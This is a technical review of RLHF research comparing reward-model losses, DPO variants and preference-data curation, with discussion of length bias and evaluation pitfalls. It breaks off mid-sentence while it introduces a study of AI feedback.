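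Theory gives a reason to expect similar results from these losses. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, and they derive both the Bradley-Terry loss and an ordinary classifier from that requirement. Only the ranking matters in best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, but in reinforcement learning the size of the score differences also affects training. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) also proves that reducing the squared error of ratings lowers an upper bound on the error in ordering pairs.

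### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Researchers could not easily compare regression with Bradley-Terry training because the two need different labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both kinds for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response on five attributes, then chose the better of the two and recorded whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Removing pairs on which annotators disagreed left 6,766 preference pairs for training. Every model started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and was tested on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

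Regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0, and regression with five heads scored 92.4. The researchers tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss, both from scratch and starting from the helpfulness regression model.

| Loss | From scratch | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin: subtracts the strength $m$ from the score gap | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled: multiplies the loss by $m$ | 92.7 | 93.7 |

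The best version trained from scratch scored 0.3 points below regression. A score of 93% on 2,985 items has a standard error of about half a point, so this gap is not evidence that either loss is better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the data format and training approach do not matter too much, as long as the model uses all the information in the labels.

The regular and scaled rows show the effects of two changes, separately and together. Scaling the loss adds 1.2 points when training from scratch and 1.0 when starting from the regression model. Starting from the regression model adds 1.2 points with the regular loss and 1.0 with the scaled loss. The two gains are nearly independent, and both can be explained by the data. Scaling a pair's loss by 3 is equivalent to including the pair three times, as Wang and colleagues note. Starting from the regression model adds a second set of labels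 with different information, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. The form of the loss still has some effect, because the margin loss uses the same strength labels but gains nothing when training from scratch.

A critique model, which learned to write the annotators' justifications before its verdict, scored 88.1, lower than the 90.0 scored by a model that learned only the verdict. Wang and colleagues caution that their dataset was small and the justifications free-form, so the result is weak evidence against critiques in general.

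Data quality had a larger effect than the choice of loss. Wang and colleagues report that Llama-3-70B models trained on three older datasets scored no more than 60% on RewardBench's hardest chat category, while one trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. In their own experiment, the regression and Bradley-Terry models trained from scratch scored between 78.5% and 85.5% in that category. The loss therefore affects close comparisons more than it affects overall scores, but still less than the dataset does.

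### VRM, where three losses tied

*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes the structure of the reward model. One part uses the prompt to estimate a weight for each objective, such as honesty or helpfulness. Another extracts features from the prompt and response. A final layer combines the weights and features into a score. The researchers train the model with the Bradley-Terry loss plus penalties that keep the weights and features close to simple starting distributions. An optional supervision term pulls the weights towards ratings in the dataset.

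The researchers tried a divergence between distributions, a squared error and a ranking loss for the supervision term, and all three led to very similar accuracy. Removing the term entirely also caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The exact form of a term that contributes so little can hardly matter, so this comparison doesn't show whether the choice of main loss matters.

The new design reached 92.4% accuracy on a cleaned subset of UltraFeedback, the dataset that supplied the training data, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary reward model. The extra ratings made little difference, so they are unlikely to explain the gain. It could come from the new structure, the penalties or both.

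The new reward model had mixed effects on the trained policies. With PPO on Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, where an AI judges responses to difficult prompts, from 55.3% to 65.5%. On Qwen3-8B, it raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 60.4% to 84.0% but lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 55.3% to 52.0%.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: an ordinary loss on curated pairs

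In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the loss unchanged and worked on the data. They had found that published variants of their earlier 27B model that used modified losses all had lower average scores than the original, although they limit this claim to that family of models.

They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and curated them in two stages. In the first, human annotators checked a small set of pairs, using search engines and AI assistants but making the final decision themselves. The researchers then ran eight rounds of the following steps:

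1. Train a reward model and test it on the human-checked pairs.
2. For each checked pair, retrieve similar unchecked pairs: eight if the model got the checked pair wrong, and fewer the more confident it was when right. With 60% confidence in the correct answer the rule retrieves four, and with 90% it retrieves one.
3. Have several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples in the prompt.

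The second stage needed no new human labels. The researchers trained a separate "gold" reward model only on the human-checked pairs. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with the gold model and also with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage. This left 26 million pairs.

The researchers used an ordinary training recipe, applying the plain Bradley-Terry loss to existing Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They used a very large batch size in the final runs, but report that this saved computing time without changing final performance.

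In an ablation on an earlier version of the data, the loss stayed the same and only the curation changed. The scores are averages over reward-model benchmarks.

| Training data | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
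| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance had added about 5 points by the last round, and reversing the labels of rejected pairs added another 4. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8B model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70B parameters. The researchers also applied their recipe to each of about 40 public datasets separately. The average scores ranged from 44.8 to 69.4, and combining all the datasets gave 68.9.

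The most striking result is on a best-of-N test, where the new 0.6B model averaged 68.8 and the earlier 27B model 61.5. A small model with good data can therefore beat one 45 times its size, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the lead came from the data, because the small model started from Qwen3 and the large one from Gemma 2. The starting model can make a large difference. When trained on the same curated pairs, the 8B models based on Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 scored 76.2 and 82.5, a 6.3-point difference almost as large as the 7.3-point gap between the 0.6B and 27B models.

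A closer comparison is between two Skywork models that both start from Llama-3.1-8B. The earlier one scored 58.7 on the same test, and the new one scored 82.5. Because the starting model is the same and the new batch size did not change performance, the data is the best explanation for most of this 23.8-point gain.

Some of the improvement, however, is probably distillation, with a small model learning the judgements of larger ones. The language models that labelled the data averaged 86.0 across seven benchmarks when they voted together, and the new 8B model averaged 85.8. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also trained only with the Bradley-Terry loss on the curated pairs, so their experiment does not show whether a different loss would have added more.

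### Long answers and the reward for length

Better data helps only if the preferences in it reflect quality. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal et al. (2023) tested how much of RLHF's reported gain came simply from longer output. They ran PPO on 7B models with three datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers), Stack (upvotes on technical questions) and RLCD (synthetic preferences about conversations).

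The bias towards longer responses is only moderate in the datasets but much stronger in the reward models. The table shows the correlation between length and reward among responses to the same prompt.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which people preferred the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
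| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To get the last row, the researchers grouped responses into 20-token length ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each range. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within ranges, about 2% of the total increase. This 2% is imprecise because few WebGPT responses from before and after PPO had similar lengths. In a run that stayed closer to the original model, the share was 15%.

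They then replaced the learned reward with a formula that measures only how close a response is to a target length. An AI judge compared the resulting policies with the SFT model. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of comparisons and standard PPO won 58%. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. A policy equal to the SFT model would win 50%, so the length-only reward recovered 75%, 113% and 108% of standard PPO's gain on the three datasets.

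The judge does not seem to reward length alone. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as standard PPO. It also beat a baseline that picked the longest of eight SFT responses, which averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model forced the policy to add length by being more descriptive. The experiment mainly weakens the case for crediting the learned reward, since a crude formula based on length did about as well with the same PPO procedure.

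Balancing the preference data by length helped inconsistently. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each length difference. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length almost disappeared, and the resulting policy wrote shorter answers and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

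Balancing training data by length can fail because of how reward models learn. Singhal and colleagues found that the models stayed uncertain about most training pairs and became confident mainly on those where the longer response won. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) attributes the length bias to the objective, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model's scores correlated with length at 0.53 even though its training data had no explicit preference for length. But the best alternative loss in that comparison only reduced the correlation to 0.47.

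### ODIN's change of objective

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, kept the preference data and changed the loss. Their reward model has two heads, one for quality ($r^Q$) and one for length ($r^L$). The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum of the two scores, and an added term separates them:

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, \text{length})\big| - \rho(r^L, \text{length})$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a training batch. The term is smallest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. Another term keeps the two heads' weights perpendicular. After training, the researchers discard the length head and use only the quality score for reinforcement learning.

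With ODIN, the rank correlation between reward and length on held-out pairs fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Policies trained with ODIN beat those trained with an ordinary reward model at similar lengths, with both PPO and a simpler algorithm. Human raters also preferred the ODIN policies to policies trained with an explicit length penalty. ODIN and the ordinary reward model learned from the same pairs, so these results are good evidence that the objective mattered.

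ODIN was still biased toward longer responses. When the better response was the longer one, ODIN identified it 82.4% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the ordinary model. When the better response was shorter, ODIN was right 45.4% of the time and the ordinary model 39.3%, both below chance. A reward model's scores can therefore have almost no correlation with length across all responses and still show a strong bias toward the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

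Later work has qualified the result in other ways. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that ODIN's main evaluation compared each policy with the SFT model, and that ODIN was tested head-to-head only against a length penalty. It also argues that fixing one bias redirects optimisation towards other biases. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) points out that such methods require researchers to know in advance which bias to remove.

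Curated data has not eliminated length bias either. Liu, Zeng and colleagues' 8B model scored 86.5% on a test where style favours the worse response, up from 49.3% for its predecessor. That is a larger improvement than ODIN's on shorter answers, although the tests differ. But *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.27 between length and reward in a Skywork 8B model. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, since a good answer sometimes has to be long.

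### Benchmark scores and the trained policy

Most of these comparisons use benchmark accuracy, which matters only if it predicts how well a policy trained with the reward model will perform. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably improve scores even on other reward-model benchmarks. A benchmark can also give an advantage to models trained on particular data. An earlier Skywork model's training data included GPT-4 judgements. Wang and colleagues' best model came within 2.2 points of that model on hard chat questions labelled by humans, but trailed it by 11 to 19 points on those labelled by GPT-4.

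Newer benchmarks predict reward models' performance better in some uses than in others. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict best-of-N results, but that success in RLHF also depends on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same model family. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared benchmark rankings of reward models with the rankings of the policies trained with them using PPO. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.37 for its own benchmark and 0.03 and 0.14 for two others.

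The gain from the Skywork data carried over to policies. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used old and new reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning and averaged the results of four tests. The policy scored 31.6 with the old 8B reward model, below the 33.2 it had reached after SFT, and 40.9 with the new one. On Qwen2.5-7B, the new reward model raised the average from 45.9 to 52.3. These improvements are large, but smaller than the 16.7-point gap between the two reward models on benchmarks. Ivison and colleagues found that better reward models brought little improvement outside mathematics.

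The choice of training algorithm can also outweigh differences between reward models. Wang and colleagues used one reward model to train the same 70B policy with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy scored 58.6 on Arena-Hard when trained with PPO and 85.0 when trained with REINFORCE. Because the algorithm can have such a large effect, a one-point lead on RewardBench is weak evidence that a new loss will produce a better policy.

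## Do newer preference losses beat DPO when the data and tuning are equal?

Since 2023, researchers have published dozens of variants of the DPO loss, usually with a reported gain over the original. When every loss gets the same data and its own tuning, variants that compare a pair's two responses perform about as well as DPO. Variants that score each response separately often do worse. Changing the preference data usually has a larger effect than changing the loss, but studies that change the data rarely change the loss as well.

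### What the new losses change

Let $h$ measure how far training has moved the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, compared with the frozen reference model:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO) both use this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta h) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

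The DPO loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, while the IPO loss is lowest at a target value of $h$, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$. If $h$ then rises from 5 to 10, the DPO loss falls from 0.47 to 0.31 and the IPO loss rises from 0 to 25, so IPO penalizes a preference that is stronger than the target.

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model. It uses the average log-probability per token, so that a response's length does not affect its score directly, and it asks for a margin $\gamma$ between the two responses:

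$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) also needs no reference model, and it merges SFT and preference training into one stage. Write $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ for the length-adjusted probabilities of the two responses, and $o = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$ for the log-odds of each. The loss is

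$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log\pi_c - \lambda\log\sigma(o_c - o_r)$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preference term.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) changes the kind of data a developer needs. It learns from single responses marked good or bad, with no pairs.

### The same stages and tuning for every loss

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses under one protocol, with a separate SFT stage followed by preference training on a fixed set of pairs. For each loss they tried at least six values of $\beta$, in most cases with four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total. On the same 8B model, the best $\beta$ was 0.003 for DPO, 1.0 for SimPO and 0.0003 for two of the other losses. Using the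 same $\beta$ for every loss would therefore have tested all but one or two of them poorly.

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in several ways, using the chosen responses for SFT and the pairs for preference training. ORPO needed the most adaptation because its developers designed it to work without a separate SFT stage.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
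|---|---|---|
| ORPO in one stage, as published | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

With the published recipes, DPO leads ORPO by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. The lead disappears when ORPO follows the same two stages as DPO, so it came from the training schedule rather than the DPO loss. The two versions of ORPO also used very different learning rates, because Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each one separately.

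A separate SFT stage helped only when the researchers also removed the SFT term from the loss. Some algebra suggests why. ORPO's preference term expands to

$$-\log\sigma(o_c - o_r) = -\log\pi_c - \log(1-\pi_r) + \log\big[\pi_c(1-\pi_r) + \pi_r(1-\pi_c)\big]$$

and its first part is the SFT loss again. The published loss therefore includes that term twice, and a model that has already been through SFT has little use for the extra copy.

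The original ORPO has no $\beta$ inside its preference term. Adding and tuning one gained another 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2. The same change to ASFT, a related one-stage loss, gained 8.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and raised the win rate on a Reddit summarisation task by 43.4 points. Comparing ASFT without $\beta$ would have made its loss look far worse than it is.

### Comparing two responses or scoring each one

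One difference between the losses remained after tuning. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores, and Gorbatovski and colleagues call them pairwise. The other four losses, which they call pointwise, include terms that push each response's score up or down on its own. The table gives Arena-Hard win rates for Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, and preference training on UltraFeedback.

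| Pairwise loss | Win rate | Pointwise loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | APO-Zero | 17.3 |
| ORPO | 20.9 | Cal-DPO | 15.2 |
| IPO | 19.1 | NCA | 15.1 |
| DPO | 19.0 | ASFT | 13.5 |
| Average | 20.1 | Average | 15.3 |

The SFT model scored 2.6, so the pointwise losses achieved about 72% of the pairwise losses' average gain over it. Each score has a margin of error of roughly two points, which is too wide to rank the four pairwise losses. The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses is much clearer, since no other way of dividing the eight losses into two groups of four, out of 70, produces as large a difference. Every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise loss on Mistral 7B. The gap was unclear on a 3B model trained on the same data, and on Reddit summarisation nearly all the losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons.

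A cleaner test keeps the formula for a response's score and changes only how the score enters the loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran this test with formulas from two more variants, AlphaPO and f-DPO, on maths problems, where a program can check the answers. With AlphaPO's formula, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 31.6% under a pairwise loss and 29.2% under a pointwise one. With f-DPO's formula, it averaged 28.4% and 27.5%. At 7B, both gaps were 0.3 points or less.

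They conclude that the pairwise structure matters most and the score formula is secondary. The f-DPO result fits poorly with the claim that the formula is secondary. Its pairwise version scored 4.4 points below DPO's 32.8%, and also below all four of the original pointwise losses. The usual score formulas may be interchangeable, but a poor one can reduce performance more than the choice between pairwise and pointwise does.

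The proposed explanation for the gap is that some prompts in the data lead to high scores for both responses and others to low scores for both. Gorbatovski and colleagues call a prompt's average score its bias. Suppose a model scores the chosen response 5 and the rejected one 3. The pairwise loss $-\log\sigma(r_c - r_r)$ is 0.13, while the pointwise loss $-\log\sigma(r_c) - \log\sigma(-r_r)$ is 3.06. If both scores drop by 4, to 1 and −1, the pairwise loss stays at 0.13 and the pointwise loss falls to 0.63. Pointwise training therefore pushes the prompt's bias toward zero even though the model already ranks the pair correctly.

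On this account, removing bias uses capacity that the model could have used to learn pairs it still gets wrong. A very small model can't learn those pairs anyway, and on an easy task the model has enough capacity for both, so the losses should differ most between these extremes. The researchers tested the idea with tiny neural networks that ranked pairs of numbers. All the losses gave equal accuracy on unbiased data. When they added 0.9 to both responses' values for half of the prompts, the pairwise losses gave higher accuracy in networks with three hidden units, and the gap closed in those with more than four.

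The evidence from language models is weaker. Models trained with pointwise losses showed less prompt bias at 8B, as the explanation predicts, but the 3B results were mixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test the explanation directly by removing the bias from a real preference dataset and checking whether the gap closes. If they are right, the advantage of a pairwise loss depends on the data. The amount of SFT data also affected the ranking. With only 3% of UltraChat, ASFT overtook ORPO and SimPO.

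### Twenty losses on school maths problems

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tested more losses on a narrower task. Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each (a seed fixes chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples). Li built the preference pairs from the model's own answers to problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and tested the trained models on other problems from the same set.

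With 19 comparisons against DPO, one is likely to look significant by chance. Li therefore required a p-value below 0.0026 instead of the usual 0.05.

| Loss | Accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP (a weighted variant) | 53.6 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | | |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

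No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. But the test could have missed gains that developers would care about. Given how much the runs varied, ORPO's 4.1-point lead would have had to be roughly six points to be significant. Li states that five seeds were enough to detect a one-point effect, which is hard to reconcile with the ORPO result. The experiment is decent evidence against very large gains, but it provides little evidence about gains of two or three points.

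Li also used published default settings instead of tuning each loss, and these appear to have suited DPO better than SimPO. Li set $\beta$ to 0.1 for both, but when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned the losses on maths data with Qwen2.5-7B, the best value was 0.1 for DPO and 20 for SimPO. Li's margin for SimPO was five times $\beta$, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues cite a recommended margin of half $\beta$. To meet the margin with Li's settings, the chosen response's tokens would have to be about 150 times as probable as the rejected response's, on average. With the best settings from the tuned 7B runs, they would have to be just over twice as probable. SimPO's large deficit is therefore weak evidence against its loss.

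A software bug adds to the uncertainty. PyTorch's data sampler used its own default seed regardless of the one Li chose, so runs that were meant to differ used the examples in the same order and produced identical models. DPO scored exactly 51.18% under three different seeds. After finding the bug, Li retrained five methods at 1.5B with three working seeds each. DPO's average fell to 49.1% and IPO's was 52.2%, with every IPO run scoring higher than every DPO run. Li estimates that the choice of loss function changes scores by about one point, but DPO and IPO, both standard losses, differed by 3.2 points in these reruns.

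The reruns did not include the other variants. Li reports that for 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds. Yet the results table shows accuracy varying between seeds for every loss. The p-values depend on this variation, but its source is unclear.

SimPO's ranking reversed at 7B, where it scored highest. Li scored the 7B answers with both a strict rule, which requires the expected answer format, and a more lenient rule for finding the answer. The 1.5B column uses the strict rule and the corrected seeds.

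| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |

SimPO drops from first to fourth under the lenient rule, so its lead reflects its answer formatting at least as much as its problem solving. The lead is also only two points, and a score near 85% on 1,319 test questions has a standard error of about one point. In addition, the seed bug reduced the 7B experiment to about one independent run per method.

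Formatting distorted the 3B results even more. Before training, the 3B model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the lenient one. After SFT, its strict score rose to 18.0%, but its lenient score fell to 44.3%.

The five methods that Li tested at 1.5B parameters differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, but scored within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a set of competition problems. The training method seems to matter mostly on the task the models trained on.

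Li advises practitioners to invest in better data, larger models or a different kind of training before new losses. The experiments support only part of that advice, because Li kept the source of the training data fixed to isolate the loss and so did not measure what better data would have achieved. The same limit applies to Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison of losses. The size of data effects can't be inferred from small differences between losses on one dataset.

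### Studies that change the data

Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on five datasets, so their scores can also be used to compare the effect of the data with that of the algorithm. The scores are averages over the whole test suite.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
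| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

The average score varies by 6.3 points across datasets under either algorithm, while PPO leads DPO by an average of 0.7. Part of that range comes from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred less safe answers. Training on it with DPO cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3. Without Chatbot Arena, the range is 4.3 points for DPO and 4.9 for PPO, still several times PPO's lead. But five datasets will tend to produce a wider range than two algorithms simply because there are more of them, so this comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the data.

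Ivison and colleagues report that good preference data improves instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points over the SFT model, and that PPO beats DPO by up to 2.5 points in maths. The two gains have different baselines, since DPO had already improved on SFT, and they were measured on different skills, so their ratio means little.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, studied which part of a preference pair matters. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained an 8B Llama model with DPO on different combinations. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores after training on UltraFeedback prompts. The model scored 12.7 before DPO.

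| Chosen response (rejected is always the worst) | Score | Rejected response (chosen is always the best) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25.8 | High | 33.6 |
| Medium | 26.7 | Medium | 34.2 |
| High | 30.9 | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | 36.5 | Worst | 36.5 |

Improving the chosen response added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one made a difference of at most 2.9 points. Better chosen responses also widen the quality gap within a pair, so Pan and colleagues separately tested the effect of the gap by keeping the chosen responses the same. A wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

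Their theory offers a reason. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

DPO makes a response more probable if it is more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones. Replacing one kind of bad rejected response with another mostly changes $\pi_l$ for responses where $\pi_w$ is already tiny, so it has little effect on the responses the trained model is likely to give.

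Pan and colleagues then dropped the preference loss and ran SFT on the best responses. The resulting model scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, recovering 97% of the gain from DPO trained on the best and worst responses. SFT recovered 67% of the gain on TruthfulQA with the same data, and 73% on AlpacaEval 2 with prompts from another dataset, Open Assistant 2.

SFT on the chosen responses can't replace DPO in general. When Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT on UltraFeedback's ordinary chosen responses, starting from an untuned Llama model, the model scored 6.7 on AlpacaEval 2. DPO on the same pairs raised the score to 23.4. This likely differs from Pan and colleagues' result because they had selected the best of five responses, which left less for a preference loss to improve, although the two studies also started from different models.

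Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, held DPO's settings constant and trained eight models on each of five public datasets. An 8B Llama model averaged 50.1 across 14 benchmarks after SFT, and between 50.2 and 54.0 after DPO, depending on the dataset. The researchers then built a mixture called UltraMix from all five datasets, keeping pairs with well-written prompts in which a separate reward model agreed with the label. The final mixture scored 56.0 with 30% fewer pairs than the best original dataset and beat that dataset on all eight models.

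Some of this gain probably comes from overfitting to the benchmarks. The first version of the mixture scored 54.2, only 0.2 points above the best original dataset, and it scored lower than that dataset on two of the smaller models. Djuhera and colleagues then added maths, coding and instruction-following examples to address its weaknesses, and measured the improvement on the same benchmarks that had guided these changes. A similar problem arises when developers tune a new loss on the test they report.

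### Labelling errors in UltraFeedback

Many of these comparisons rely on UltraFeedback, so errors in it could affect the evidence about losses as well as the trained models. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found mislabelled pairs in the widely used paired version of the dataset. Djuhera and colleagues found that their reward model ranked the responses in the labelled order in only 70–80% of pairs in UltraFeedback and three other general datasets. The other 20–30% are not necessarily mislabelled, since reward models also make mistakes and some pairs contain nearly identical responses.

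Correcting the labels has helped models only a little. UltraFeedback includes an overall rating for each response and separate ratings for qualities such as truthfulness. When Ivison and colleagues based the labels on the average of the separate ratings instead of the overall rating, DPO's average score rose from 60.3 to 61.0. Gao and colleagues' comparison includes a method that reverses the labels a reward model flags as wrong. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, it raised DPO's score from 15.1 to 15.4 for a Mistral 7B model and from 18.2 to 19.1 for Llama 3 8B. Neither correction is likely to have caught every error, so wrong labels lower scores by at least this much.

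Removing pairs had a much larger effect. Gao and colleagues split the data in half, trained a model with DPO on each half, and used each model to measure the loss on the other half. They repeated this three times, kept the 50% of pairs with the lowest average loss, and trained on those from easiest to hardest. The AlpacaEval 2 scores rose to 27.1 and 24.9. These models also tend to write longer responses, though the length-controlled score should limit any advantage from length.

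Gao and colleagues argue that the discarded pairs were mostly too difficult for the model rather than mislabelled. As evidence, they report that the best share of the data to keep grew from 64% for a 3B model to 81% for a 14B model, and that reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs did not help. But they ran the label-reversal test on a smaller dataset known for its high quality, so it is weak evidence about labelling errors in UltraFeedback.

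The filter also acts somewhat like a change of objective, because it removes many of the misranked pairs that DPO weights most heavily. A loss that gave these pairs little weight might produce a similar gain.

### The case for new losses

Gao and colleagues' results also contain some of the best recent evidence for new losses. With the full, unfiltered UltraFeedback dataset, DPO scored 15.1 on Mistral and 18.2 on Llama. SimPO scored much higher, at 21.5 and 22.0, as did another variant, WPO, at 24.4 and 23.1. But IPO, KTO and ORPO all scored below DPO on both models, so a loss was not better just because it was newer.

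The size of SimPO's lead over DPO probably depends on how well researchers tuned DPO. Gao and colleagues took their DPO scores from the paper that introduced SimPO. On Arena-Hard, those scores put SimPO 7.5 points ahead for Llama 3 8B. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both losses on Llama 3.1 8B with the same preference dataset, SimPO led by 2.5 points and the margins of error overlapped. The starting models differed, but a weak DPO baseline plausibly explains much of the difference between the two leads.

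The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses is sounder evidence that objectives matter, since it appeared with equal data and extensive tuning on two model families. It gives less support for replacing DPO, because DPO is one of the pairwise losses, which did better, and the pointwise losses are all newer. So far, controlled comparisons have been more useful for identifying losses to avoid than for finding one that reliably beats DPO. They all used fixed preference pairs, and the rankings could differ when a model trains on its own fresh responses.

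A new loss can also be useful without a higher score. SimPO needs no reference model, and in Li's experiments it took 14 minutes to train a 1.5B model, compared with 20 for DPO. At 7B the saving was proportionally smaller, at about 330 minutes compared with 360. KTO can learn from single ratings, such as a user's thumbs-up. DPO cannot use these until someone turns them into pairs, so a comparison on equal data does not measure this advantage.

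## Do reinforcement learning gains come from the feedback signal or from the teacher, prompts and templates?

The comparisons of preference losses all used fixed pairs. In a full reinforcement learning pipeline, other parts can also raise the score, including the teacher that writes the first training responses, the source of the responses that receive feedback, and the prompt template. A badly measured starting score can also inflate the gain. In several prominent cases, researchers later traced much of the reported gain to one of these factors rather than to the feedback. The feedback still mattered when the teacher was weak, and correct rewards were more reliable than random ones on newly written problems.

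### A stronger teacher in place of feedback

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model instead of a human to choose between two responses. Developers of open models commonly began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on responses written by GPT-3.5, then trained on preferences from GPT-4, a stronger model. Scores rose in the second stage, and the feedback was credited for the gain, although this was also the first stage to use GPT-4.

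Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, separated these explanations by varying the teacher, which writes the SFT responses, as well as the feedback. They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a dataset with GPT-3.5 responses, and trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. Their feedback pipeline had three steps:

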